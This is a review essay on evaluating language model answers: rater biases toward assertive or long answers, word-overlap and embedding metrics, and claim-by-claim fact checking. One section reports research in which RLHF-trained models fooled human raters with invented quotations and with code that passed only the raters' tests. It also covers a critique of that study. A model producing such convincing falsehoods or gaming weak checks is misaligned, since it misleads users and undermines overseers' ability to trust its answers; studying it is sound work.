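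Raters may have marked mismatched answers down for factual errors because a true statement can look false under the wrong request, rather than because the answers made a bad impression. For example, a product description that says "it holds two litres" may be true of a kettle but look false under a request about a toaster. This doesn't explain the lower marks for contradiction, since whether a text contradicts itself doesn't depend on the request. Raters did not mark the mismatched answers down for repetition, refusal or formatting, which suggests that a bad impression mostly affects the labels that take some work to get right.

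Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, found similar confusion when people evaluated several chatbots over three rounds. Evaluators often failed to distinguish between correctness, relevance, groundedness and consistency. They also relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser, but each round changed both the tasks and the scoring form, so the study can't show which change was responsible. Rating each quality separately is still better than giving one overall score, but evaluators may still confuse the qualities.

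### Telling a model how to sound

In their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues changed the tone of the answers. They gave five models the same kinds of request as before, sometimes with an extra instruction that raters could not see. One instruction told the model to sound cautious and uncertain, as if it didn't know the topic, and another told it to be authoritative and persuasive. Two more asked for very simple and very technical language, respectively.

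Three separate groups of crowd workers rated the 1,500 answers for overall quality, for errors, and for tone. Changing the instructions might also change how many errors a model actually makes, so the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table compares the two sets of factual-error rates, excluding answers where the model refused the request.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors according to crowd workers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
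|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

In the first three rows, crowd workers judged the authoritative answers the most accurate and the cautious ones the least, while the researchers found the reverse. Based on the rates in these rows, crowd workers caught at most about one in eleven of the factual errors in authoritative answers, but may have caught more than half of those in cautious answers. Inconsistency with the request followed the same pattern. Whether the language was simple or technical affected crowd workers' judgements of accuracy much less.

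The cautious answers probably contained fewer errors because they tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. LaMDA's groundedness score has the same problem, since a chatbot can raise it by claiming less.

The researchers checked 300 answers for each kind of error, or about 60 per instruction, so the error rate for each instruction could easily be ten percentage points too high or too low. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that an authoritative tone makes a model less accurate. The difference between 2.2% and 24.6% is far too large to be sampling error, though some of it may come from stricter standards, and Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own labels are not strictly unbiased. But stricter standards alone wouldn't explain why the two groups differed by about 22 points on authoritative answers and only 5 on cautious ones.

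The effort of looking things up can't fully explain why crowd workers miss problems in authoritative answers. Spotting repetition requires no outside knowledge, yet crowd workers found it in 1.2% of these answers and the researchers found it in 10.5%. Perhaps people read more quickly when an answer sounds knowledgeable.

### What the 0.68 correlation means

Across the answers, ratings of overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with ratings of assertiveness and 0.53 with ratings of complexity, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Good answers may sound more assertive because they are good, so the 0.68 does not necessarily measure the size of a bias.

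The hidden instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. When Hosking and colleagues asked one model how to make sloe gin, the cautious version said it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how distillers make ordinary gin. A rater would reasonably score that lower than a recipe. The instruction to be cautious also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Some of the correlation therefore reflects real differences in helpfulness, so the comparison of error rates is better evidence that tone misleads people.

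The researchers looked for signs that RLHF makes models more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere. They call the result preliminary because the models also differed in other ways. Still, the comparison shows that answers can differ in assertiveness and earn similar ratings.

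### Longer explanations make readers surer

Hosking and colleagues found that raters preferred longer answers until repetition became a problem. This could be a bias or a sensible preference for more information. The study design in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) helps to separate the two. Participants saw models' answers with explanations of three lengths and three levels of expressed certainty, and rated how confident they were that each answer was correct.

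Longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Suppose a reader's average confidence is 70% for correct answers and 60% for incorrect ones. If longer explanations raise these figures to 80% and 70%, the reader is more confident in both, but the gap is still ten points. If the extra text had contained useful evidence, the gap should have widened.

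The wording of the explanations also had a strong effect. People were less confident in answers whose explanations expressed uncertainty, as they should be. Confident wording is harmful when models use it for right and wrong answers alike, but it would be useful if it matched how likely the answer was to be right.

Both effects matter for rankings. Arena's style control adjusts for length and formatting but not for an assertive tone. Language models used as judges often favour longer answers too.

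People can prefer ChatGPT's answers for their style even when many of those answers contain mistakes. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kabir and colleagues, *Who Answers It Better?*, in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones on 39% of programming questions, even though 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attribute this preference to ChatGPT's long, chatty style.

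Asking raters to take more time may not help much. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues had people judge the truth of claims using retrieved text, a model's explanations, or both. The time people took barely correlated with their accuracy (0.10). Among those who had only a model's explanation, the correlation was −0.54, perhaps because people who were struggling took longer. When people judged wrongly, their average confidence was still above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. People who saw retrieved text instead of explanations were even more confident, whether they were right or wrong, so explanations weren't the only cause of misplaced confidence.

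Hosking and colleagues found that when raters checked an answer for specific errors before giving it an overall score, the score followed those errors more closely. This change is easy to make, but the score then also depends on which errors the researchers chose to list, and raters still have to notice them.

### Does RLHF make wrong answers more convincing?

If raters approve of answers that merely look right, training a model to win their approval might make it better at looking right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this by having people judge answers from models before and after RLHF.

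The experiment depends on distinguishing correctness, human approval and the *reward*, the score a model receives during training. The reward only approximates approval, because training needs far more judgements than people can supply. A model can therefore learn whatever earns a high reward, and if the reward has the same weaknesses as human raters, the model's answers may fool the raters too.

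One task was reading comprehension. Each question concerned a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and the model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. Wen and colleagues ran the training with two different *reward models* (models trained to imitate human judgements). One had learned from people's verdicts on arguments of this kind, and the other had learned from Chatbot Arena votes.

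The other task was programming. A program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, out of an average of 34. This standard resembles what raters did in a pilot study, where they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes for each answer. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it. The researchers paid more for correct judgments and had already excluded people who blindly agreed with the model during practice.

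| Setting | Change in approval | Raters' wrong verdicts | Wrong answers that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase. In the first setting, raters' verdicts after training were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

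The raters kept making an effort after the model's training. They still used the full three minutes on answers about a passage, and they spent slightly longer on programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so in three minutes they could check only parts of it.

In one example, the trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with invented quotations full of precise economic figures, and the rater cited those figures as a reason to agree. In another, the trained model wrote an incorrect program that passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The program the model wrote before training passed 58.3% of the full set, but the rater recognized that it was wrong because it failed the first test and was easier to read.

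Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding models for being correct. The models became correct more often, and false approvals rose much less than under the other rewards. This suggests that the damage came from rewarding appearances rather than from further training in general.

### The stories the model could not read

The reading results are weaker evidence than they first appear. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reran the experiment because they wanted to build on it. Reward again rose without a rise in accuracy, but their trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

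Chandna and colleagues traced the likely cause to the code, which cut each passage to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Llama 2 can take in at most 4,096 tokens, so some cutting was necessary, but not nearly that much. They asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that about 86–88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage. The model being trained therefore usually could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise it. Training could improve little except how convincing the arguments sounded.

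Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training that used Arena votes, with several corrections. They gave the full passage to both models, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before choosing an answer. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

The shortened passages were only part of the cause. Chandna and colleagues shortened them again while keeping the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The newer model or the new instructions must have made some difference, but the researchers didn't have enough computing time to find out which.

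The original team replied that they had limited the reward model deliberately. They argued that real raters have too little time to check a long article, so a reward model without access to the article is a fair imitation of them. They had never instructed the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded deception. They also said that shortening inputs is common in training software, and that companies with less computing power than the largest laboratories may still have to do it.

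The point about raters is reasonable, though the paper should have disclosed the choice. But raters' lack of time doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model that had to answer. The paper also presented its method as a standard RLHF pipeline, and many readers took its results as evidence about ordinary training.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so their critique also has an important gap. At 72% accuracy, the model was still wrong on 28% of questions, and nobody measured how often people would have approved those wrong answers. RLHF could make a model right more often and still make its remaining mistakes harder to spot.

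The programming result is better supported. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but even the critics doubted that this explained most of the effect.

Taken together, the two papers support a narrower claim than the original title makes. When a model can't find the right answer and whoever rewards it can't check, training can produce more convincing wrong answers. Such cases do occur in practice, for example when a user asks about a document the model hasn't seen, but these experiments can't show how common the effect is in commercial models. (Whether RLHF makes models indifferent to the truth is a separate question, which a measure called the Bullshit Index addresses.)

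### Measuring whether a justification helps

The false-approval rate is a flawed measure because a rater could reduce it to zero by rejecting every answer. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose a score that counts both wrong approvals and wrong rejections. It measures what they call *error verifiability*, which is how well an answer's justification helps a reader judge whether the answer is correct.

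The method compares raters' verdicts on the answer alone with their verdicts on the answer plus its justification. It sorts answers into four groups by whether the answer is correct and whether the rater accepted it without seeing the justification.

| Symbol | The answer is | Without the justification, the rater | What the justification should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| v_FP | wrong | accepts it | expose the error |
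| v_TN | wrong | rejects it | leave the doubt in place |
| v_FN | right | rejects it | remove the doubt |
| v_TP | right | accepts it | leave the trust in place |

Each v is the share of answers in that group on which the rater reaches the right verdict after seeing the justification. The final score is the plain average:

v_bal = (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP) / 4

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a rater accepts every answer. The rater's verdicts are right 90% of the time, which looks impressive. But the rater misjudges every wrong answer and correctly judges every right one, so the score is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5. A rater who rejects every answer also scores 0.5. A rater can score higher only by telling right answers from wrong ones.

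Zhu and colleagues first ran a small study with 19 university students, who judged solutions to competition mathematics problems without scratch paper or a calculator. Half of the 40 answers were wrong. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the justification. With about 145 judgements in each condition, that is a difference of roughly four judgements, which could easily be chance. The study doesn't show that justifications did harm, but it gives no sign that they helped these students.

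### More accurate models often scored lower

For the main experiments, Zhu and colleagues used three small language models as raters instead of the students. The models agreed moderately with the students (a kappa of about 0.5) as long as they could reason in writing before judging a bare answer. The researchers then scored seven models on five sets of questions. The table shows the results for three of those seven on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

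| Model | Answers correct | v_bal | Wrong answers rejected, if the rater had accepted them unaided | Wrong answers rejected, if the rater had rejected them unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 56.3% | 0.654 | 47.9% | 84.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.1% | 0.590 | 16.6% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.3% | 0.563 | 5.2% | 27.5% |

DeepSeek-V3 was the most accurate of the three, but its justifications were the least useful for catching mistakes. When raters had rejected one of its wrong answers unaided, they rejected it again only 27.5% of the time after seeing the justification. One exception to the pattern was Llama 4 Maverick, which had the highest score of all seven models on competition mathematics while answering 90.3% of the questions correctly.

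This evidence has several limits. Each set had only 200 questions, so accurate models made few mistakes to study. DeepSeek-V3 made about 33 on MMLU but only about three on competition mathematics. A strong model's mistakes are also likely to be on harder questions, where any justification would be difficult to check, and the raters were small models that may not have been able to judge them. Finally, the raters could reason before judging a bare answer but had to give an immediate verdict when they saw the justification. In the sample from the student study, letting them reason in both cases raised their accuracy on justified answers from 84.8% to 90.8%. The raters may therefore have doubted justified answers less partly because they could not reason first.

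The same study offers indirect evidence on whether training on preferences makes errors harder to see. Zhu and colleagues followed an open model, Tulu 3.1, through its stages of training. On school arithmetic problems, training on preferences between answers raised its accuracy from 65.9% to 82.2%. Of the wrong answers that raters had accepted unaided, they caught 71.7% with the justification's help before this stage and 60.2% after it. Wen and colleagues would predict this drop, but it would also occur if training had fixed the obvious mistakes and left the subtle ones. On competition mathematics, the overall verifiability score rose slightly at the same stage.

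### Two methods that helped

Making justifications easier to read did not reliably help. Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite justifications as numbered steps, in a professional style, or in a shorter form. On school arithmetic, all three styles lowered the score for every model tested, and on other tasks the effects were small and mixed.

Hedging looked more promising because Steyvers and colleagues had found that readers respond sensibly to expressions of uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues ranked answers by the model's own confidence and rewrote the least confident ones to sound unsure. The gains were usually below 0.02, and rewriting every answer often worked as well as rewriting only the least confident ones, because the confidence measures were too poor at identifying wrong answers to target the hedges correctly.

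The two methods that helped used information from outside the justification. In *reflect-and-rephrase*, a model compares an answer with other answers to the same question and rewrites the justification to point out where they disagree. This raised scores on mathematics by 0.024 to 0.083 for all three models tested. It had no consistent benefit on factual questions, perhaps because knowing that two answers disagree about a fact doesn't reveal which is right.

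For factual questions, Zhu and colleagues used a method called *oracle-rephrase*. A small model lists the claims in a justification, a stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) checks each one, and the small model adds notes next to claims that the checker found false or couldn't verify. Scores rose by 0.026 to 0.086. The raters in these tests were again language models, so the benefit to people is unknown. The method also requires a stronger model, and a reader with access to one could ask it the original question.

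## Scoring an answer by its likeness to other texts

A formula can score answers faster than human raters can, and at almost no cost. Most such formulas measure likeness, either between a model's predictions and text that people wrote, or between its answer and a *reference answer* that someone wrote or approved beforehand.

### Perplexity

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. *Perplexity* measures how well those probabilities predict an existing text:

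perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model's uncertainty at each token was, on average, equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and the minimum is 1. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) explains that perplexities are comparable only between models that split text into the same tokens and are tested on the same kind of text.

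In 2020 perplexity looked like a cheap substitute for human ratings. Adiwardana and colleagues trained versions of Meena that differed in size and training time, and measured each version's perplexity, or how well it predicted conversations it hadn't seen. The better a version predicted them, the more sensible and specific crowd workers found its replies, with an R² of 0.93 in free chats and 0.94 on the fixed openings.

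But all these versions were trained on the same conversations and chose their replies in the same way. Adiwardana and colleagues then raised the best version's SSA from 72% to 79% by filtering its replies and tuning how it chose them. Neither change affects perplexity, so perplexity did not reflect the improvement.

A model's most probable reply isn't necessarily a good one. When the researchers asked Meena why it liked the ocean and searched for the most probable replies, the top one was "Why don't you like the ocean?" Most of the others were variations on not liking the ocean but loving it. Replies drawn at random according to the model's probabilities were more varied and had more content.

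The link between perplexity and quality weakened further once developers began training models to answer well instead of only to imitate. *LIMA* (2023) describes a model trained on a small set of carefully chosen answers. As training went on, its perplexity on posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange got worse while its answers got better, according to ratings by ChatGPT. Perplexity probably got worse because the model was learning to write less like a typical Stack Exchange user. The researchers chose the best version by hand, using 50 examples.

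Such training also concentrates probability on fewer tokens. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), replies from a model without this training fell into about three times as many distinct groups as the trained model's replies, but a reward model scored the trained model's replies much higher. A trained model's high probability for its own answer may therefore show only that training has narrowed the range of answers it gives.

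Perplexity also combines how often a model is right with how sure it is. Suppose model A gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right and is always 99% sure, while model B gets 70% right and is always 70% sure. A's perplexity is about 2.5 and B's is about 1.8. Lower is better, so the less accurate model gets the better score. A model that gave yes and no a 50% chance each would score 2, which is also better than A. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that a more confident model gets a better perplexity only if its accuracy rises enough to match.

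Averaging over a long text can also hide a single wrong token, even one that reverses the meaning, such as a missing "not". If a model is certain of 999 correct tokens and gives the last correct token a chance of one in a thousand, its perplexity is about 1.007, even though it will almost certainly get that token wrong. Veličković and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of models, if a model can confidently copy a certain string of bits at any length, there must be other long strings that it copies wrongly with almost no effect on perplexity.

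### Counting shared words

Perplexity describes a model, so comparing individual answers usually requires a reference. Researchers in machine translation developed *BLEU*, which counts how many of an answer's words, and runs of two, three and four words, also occur in the reference:

BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the answer's single words that match, p₂ the share of its two-word runs, and so on. The brevity penalty lowers the score of an answer that is shorter than the reference. *ROUGE* is a family of similar scores that comes from research on summaries. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. It divides the length of that sequence by the length of the answer (precision) and by the length of the reference (recall), then combines precision and recall into one score.

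Suppose the reference answer to the question about last night's rice is "Rice left out overnight is not safe to eat." One model's answer is "Throw it away, because bacteria may have grown." Another model's answer is "Rice left out overnight is safe to eat."

The first reply is correct but shares no words with the reference, so it scores 0 on both BLEU and ROUGE-L.

The second reply is dangerously wrong. All 8 of its words match the reference, as do 6 of its 7 two-word runs, 4 of its 6 three-word runs and 2 of its 5 four-word runs. The fourth root of 1 × 0.857 × 0.667 × 0.4 is 0.69. The reply is one word shorter than the reference, which makes the brevity penalty 0.88, so BLEU is 0.88 × 0.69 ≈ 0.61. For ROUGE-L, precision is 8/8 and recall is 8/9, which give a score of 0.94.

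The same problem occurs with real answers. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) examines translations of the physician Galen's ancient Greek. Experts gave one of ChatGPT's translations a near-perfect score of 95.7, but its BLEU score was 9.1% because it used different words from the published translation.

### Comparing meanings

Newer scores try to give credit for different wording. They use an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a word or a text so that items with similar meanings get similar lists. *Cosine similarity* compares two of these lists, a and b, as directions in space:

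cosine(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Researchers can embed a whole answer and a whole reference as vectors and take the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

*BERTScore* (2019) introduced a method that compares an answer with a reference text, token by token. To calculate precision, the method finds the most similar reference token for each token in the answer and averages these similarities. To calculate recall, it does the same starting from the reference. F1 combines precision and recall.

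To score the rice replies by hand, suppose that identical words have a similarity of 1 and that every other word's best match has a similarity of 0.5. The correct reply now scores 0.5 instead of 0. The wrong reply has a precision of 1 and a recall of (8 + 0.5) / 9 = 0.94, because only "not" has no identical match. Its F1 is 0.97, so it still scores far higher than the correct reply.

Real embeddings often treat "not" as a minor change. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about research grants gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98. BERTScore has the same weakness, according to the tests reviewed in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023). Several groups have trained embeddings to respond more strongly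 to negation, as in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025).

### Early tests against people and trivial answers

These scores suit translation, since two good translations of a sentence usually have a lot in common, but conversation is much harder to score this way. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone who suggests seeing a film. The reference reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." A reply that accepts and mentions a new film about Turing is just as reasonable, but its BLEU score is 0.

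Twenty-five volunteers rated how appropriate replies were, from 1 to 5, in 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from a technical forum about Ubuntu, a computer operating system. Each conversation had five replies, including one written by a person and one picked at random from elsewhere. On Twitter, the best word-overlap score (BLEU with runs of up to two words) had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the volunteers' ratings, and ROUGE had 0.12. On Ubuntu, no score had a correlation clearly different from zero. The average ratings from two random halves of the group correlated at about 0.95, so inconsistent ratings don't explain these weak results.

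Even the 0.36 partly reflected words that carry little meaning. It fell to 0.20 when Liu and colleagues removed punctuation and common words such as "the". These figures are rough because they come from only 100 replies per source, but they give little reason to trust the scores for conversation.

In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) tested ROUGE-L on plainly bad answers to questions from ELI5, a collection of Reddit posts that ask for simple explanations. Their own system, which led the public ranking, looked up Wikipedia passages and wrote a paragraph based on them. They compared its ROUGE-L score with those of human answers, some trivial tricks and two earlier systems that also looked up documents (RAG and BART + DPR).

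| Answer | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| RAG | 16.1 |
| A random answer to some other question | 16.2 |
| BART + DPR | 18.5 |
| The question itself, copied five times | 20.0 |
| The longest human answer, scored against the other human answers | 21.2 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 |

Copying the question scored higher than both earlier systems on these questions. On a separate hidden test set, it scored higher than RAG and came within half a point of the other system. In the table, the new system also scores higher than people, but volunteers who compared its answers with the longest human ones preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%.

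The researchers then replaced the Wikipedia passages with random ones. This should have made the answers much worse if the system had been basing them on the retrieved passages, but ROUGE-L only fell from 24.42 to 24.20, and volunteers had no clear preference between the two sets of answers. A likely reason is that at least 81% of the test questions appeared in paraphrased form in the training data, so the system had little need to look anything up. This control is worth copying because a system can retrieve relevant documents without using them in its answer.

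### When word overlap works

BLEU can predict people's preferences surprisingly well when the references are good. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with two answers and a visitor's vote on which was better. They had strong models write references and predicted that the answer with the higher BLEU score would win. With five references per prompt, this matched the vote 74.2% of the time, compared with roughly 76% to 78% for two reward models and 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer.

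BLEU's agreement with visitors' votes depended heavily on the quality of the reference. Agreement was over 72% with a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but 60.9% with one from a very small model, which was worse than choosing by length. In effect, BLEU was measuring how closely an answer resembled what a strong model would have written. That helps in judging a weaker model, but helps little in judging one that is better than the model writing the references. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics, where the same result can be written in many ways. The votes themselves reward style as well as substance.

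Results in specialist fields vary just as much. *BenGER* (2026) compared automatic scores with human grades on 45 answers to German legal problems, where the graders didn't know who had written each answer. The correlation with the grades was 0.70 for BLEU and 0.32 for embeddings. The graders marked against the reference solution, which favours any score that does the same, and a legal answer has to use particular terms. In *EuroExec* (2026), experts scored answers about business decisions. On 32 questions, the correlation with their scores was 0.27 for BLEU and 0.37 for ROUGE, and neither was useful for ranking the models.

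### RECOM's mismatched answers

An automatic score should at least be higher for a real answer than for a senseless one, and higher for a better model than for a worse one. Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) tested these two requirements separately in *RECOM*.

The researchers collected 15,000 questions that people had posted on Reddit's AskReddit forum in September 2025, after the tested models had finished training. Most ask for opinions or experiences, such as what the least stressful job is. Five models with 7 to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) answered each question in under 50 words. The researchers removed every question that any of the five had declined to answer, leaving 11,528. They used all the direct replies from Reddit users as references, typically 14 per question.

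For the mismatched control, they shuffled each model's answers so that each question was paired with an answer to a different question. Shuffling keeps the length and fluency of the answers exactly the same and removes only their connection to the question.

Krishnappa and colleagues express differences as an *effect size*, which is the average difference divided by how widely the scores vary. An effect size of 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large. The table gives scores in per cent. MoverScore, in the last row, measures how far the embeddings of one text's words would have to move to match those of the other, and it can be negative.

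| Score | Real answers, by model | Mismatched answers | Largest effect size between two models | The same, after adjusting for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 28.6 to 29.2 | 4.7 | below 0.1 | – |
| BERTScore precision | 84.8 to 86.7 | 83.5 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| BERTScore F1 | 85.3 to 86.6 | 84.3 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| MoverScore | −2.1 to −0.8 | −6.7 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

An answer to the wrong question gets a BERTScore of 84%, so a score of 86% is less impressive than it sounds, and readers learn very little from it without that baseline.

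Cosine similarity separated real answers from mismatched ones well, with an effect size of about 2, compared with about 0.8 for BERTScore precision. This was the largest effect size of any automatic score in the study. But cosine similarity gave all five models nearly the same average.

BERTScore precision seemed to distinguish the models. An effect size of 0.63 would mean that one model beat the other on roughly 74% of questions, if the differences follow a bell curve. However, the ranking by precision nearly matched the order from shortest to longest answers, from Qwen2.5 at 12 words per answer to Llama 3.1 at 33. Precision depends on how many of an answer's words have a match, and the researchers kept only the best-matching Reddit reply for each question, so a three-word answer has a good chance of matching some reply almost completely.

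To adjust for length, they fitted one straight line predicting score from word count across all five models' answers, then subtracted the prediction from each score. The largest effect size fell to 0.09, or a win on about 54% of questions. As with Arena's style control, this adjustment could also remove a real advantage if the shorter answers were better because they were short. But a ranking that can be nearly reproduced by counting words is weak evidence of quality. Length was also a confounder in *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), where it alone could match complex methods for detecting false answers.

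Krishnappa and colleagues conclude that the scores trade one job off against the other. They suggest this happens because of how developers train the embeddings behind cosine similarity. Training pulls related texts together and pushes unrelated texts apart, so five answers on the same topic end up close to one another. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by comparing embeddings trained in different ways. MoverScore also fits poorly, because its differences between models mostly remained after the adjustment for length.

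### Were the five models really different?

Krishnappa and colleagues argue that the trade-off must come from the scores, because every score was applied to the same answers. That explains why the scores conflict, but it doesn't show that cosine similarity failed to detect a real difference between the five models. If the models were equally good, even a perfect measure would score them the same. The researchers acknowledge this, and the language models they used as judges also rated the five similarly, except that they rated longer answers as more relevant.

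At least two of the five models do differ on other tests. Chang and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B averaged 51.2 on four sets of demanding requests, while Llama 3.1 8B averaged 40.1. But a stronger model has little chance to do better when it has 50 words to say what it does first after waking up, a question one model answered with "Brushing my teeth." RECOM also used compressed versions of the models, and dropping every question that any model refused removed one difference between them. So the models may well have been nearly equal on this task, even if they differ on others.

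A fairer test would use models that clearly differ. *Pass or Fail?* (Kyriazi, Kasoura and Prokopidis, 2026) comes closer, testing four models on questions from Greek school and university entrance exams. A model judge's average scores for the open-ended answers ranged from 31% to 84% across the models and the two sets of exams. The researchers also scored these answers with BERTScore, and concluded that traditional metrics are inadequate for evaluating complex reasoning. That conclusion depends on the judge, which occasionally gave a wrong answer a quarter of the marks just for effort.

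The mismatched control is also easy to pass, because an answer about breakfast pastries will look unlike a discussion of whether money buys happiness under almost any measure of meaning. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined a claim, based partly on high cosine similarities between replies, that different models all write much the same thing. Replies to unrelated prompts had a median cosine similarity of about 0.11, but replies to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and to a thief, had a median of 0.70 to 0.72. Much of the similarity therefore came from answering the same prompt, whether or not the ideas agreed.

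Schaeffer and colleagues used a different embedding from the ones in RECOM, so their exact figures don't apply to RECOM, though the same problem probably does. Cosine similarity's effect size of 2 shows that it can detect an answer on the right topic, but Krishnappa and colleagues say they did not test whether it tracks quality. A harder control would pair each question with a wrong answer on the right topic, such as "Rice left out overnight is safe to eat."

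## Checking an answer claim by claim against sources

Checking an answer against evidence avoids the main weakness of likeness scores because it tests the answer's claims rather than its wording. LaMDA's raters did a simple version of this when they judged whether authoritative sources supported a reply. Other methods define support more precisely, split long answers into small claims, and use language models for much of the checking.

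### What counts as support

A sentence might not make a definite claim without its context. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot about George Harrison's first solo album and then asks how old he was when it came out. The chatbot replies, "he was 25 years old". Since "he" could be anyone out of context, a rater has to check the fuller statement that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out.

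The Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS) protocol has two steps. The rater first reads the conversation and the reply, without the source, and decides whether everything in the reply is understandable. If it is, the rater then reads the source and decides whether it would be accurate to put "According to this source..." before the reply. For example, a passage that gives George Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and an album's release as November 1968 supports the reply that he was 25 when the album came out, though the rater has to do the subtraction.

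Rashkin and colleagues hide the source in the first step because people read unclear sentences charitably, especially when they have a source to fill the gaps. In the second step, a reply fails if any part of it goes beyond the source, if its wording is misleading, or if it leaves out important context.

Trained, full-time raters applied these rules fairly consistently. Five people judged each item, and any two of them agreed about support 88% to 92% of the time, depending on the task (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.69 to 0.79). They agreed less with two of the researchers (0.54 and 0.61), who were stricter about ambiguous names. Even with practice, a rater took over four minutes to judge a news summary.

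The scores were also higher when the model saw the source document, as they should be. Raters found that the document supported about 87% of the understandable replies from a small model trained to answer from it, compared with 22% to 25% for a version that never saw it.

Text can fail this test and still be true. Only 54% of the summaries that journalists wrote for their own articles passed, compared with 99% of the summaries from a program that copied sentences from the articles. Some journalists presumably included things they knew that the article didn't mention.

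### Splitting an answer into facts

AIS fails a whole answer for one unsupported part, so a biography with a single wrong date gets the same verdict as one that is pure invention. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, instead count *atomic facts*, short statements that each contain one piece of information:

FActScore = facts supported by the source / all facts in the answer

The score is an average over a model's answers, excluding those where it declined to answer.

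Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. A model drafted a list of the claims in each biography, one group of people corrected the list, and another group checked the claims against Wikipedia. The share of claims that Wikipedia supported was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT, and 71.5% for Perplexity, which could search the web. ChatGPT's share fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. Min and colleagues scored individual claims rather than whole sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

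Perplexity's score of 71.5% reflects irrelevant facts as well as unsupported ones. Checkers marked some facts as irrelevant to the person, and the published counts imply that these were still included in the total. Perplexity had many of them because it often copied search results that had little to do with the request. Without them, its score would be about 85%.

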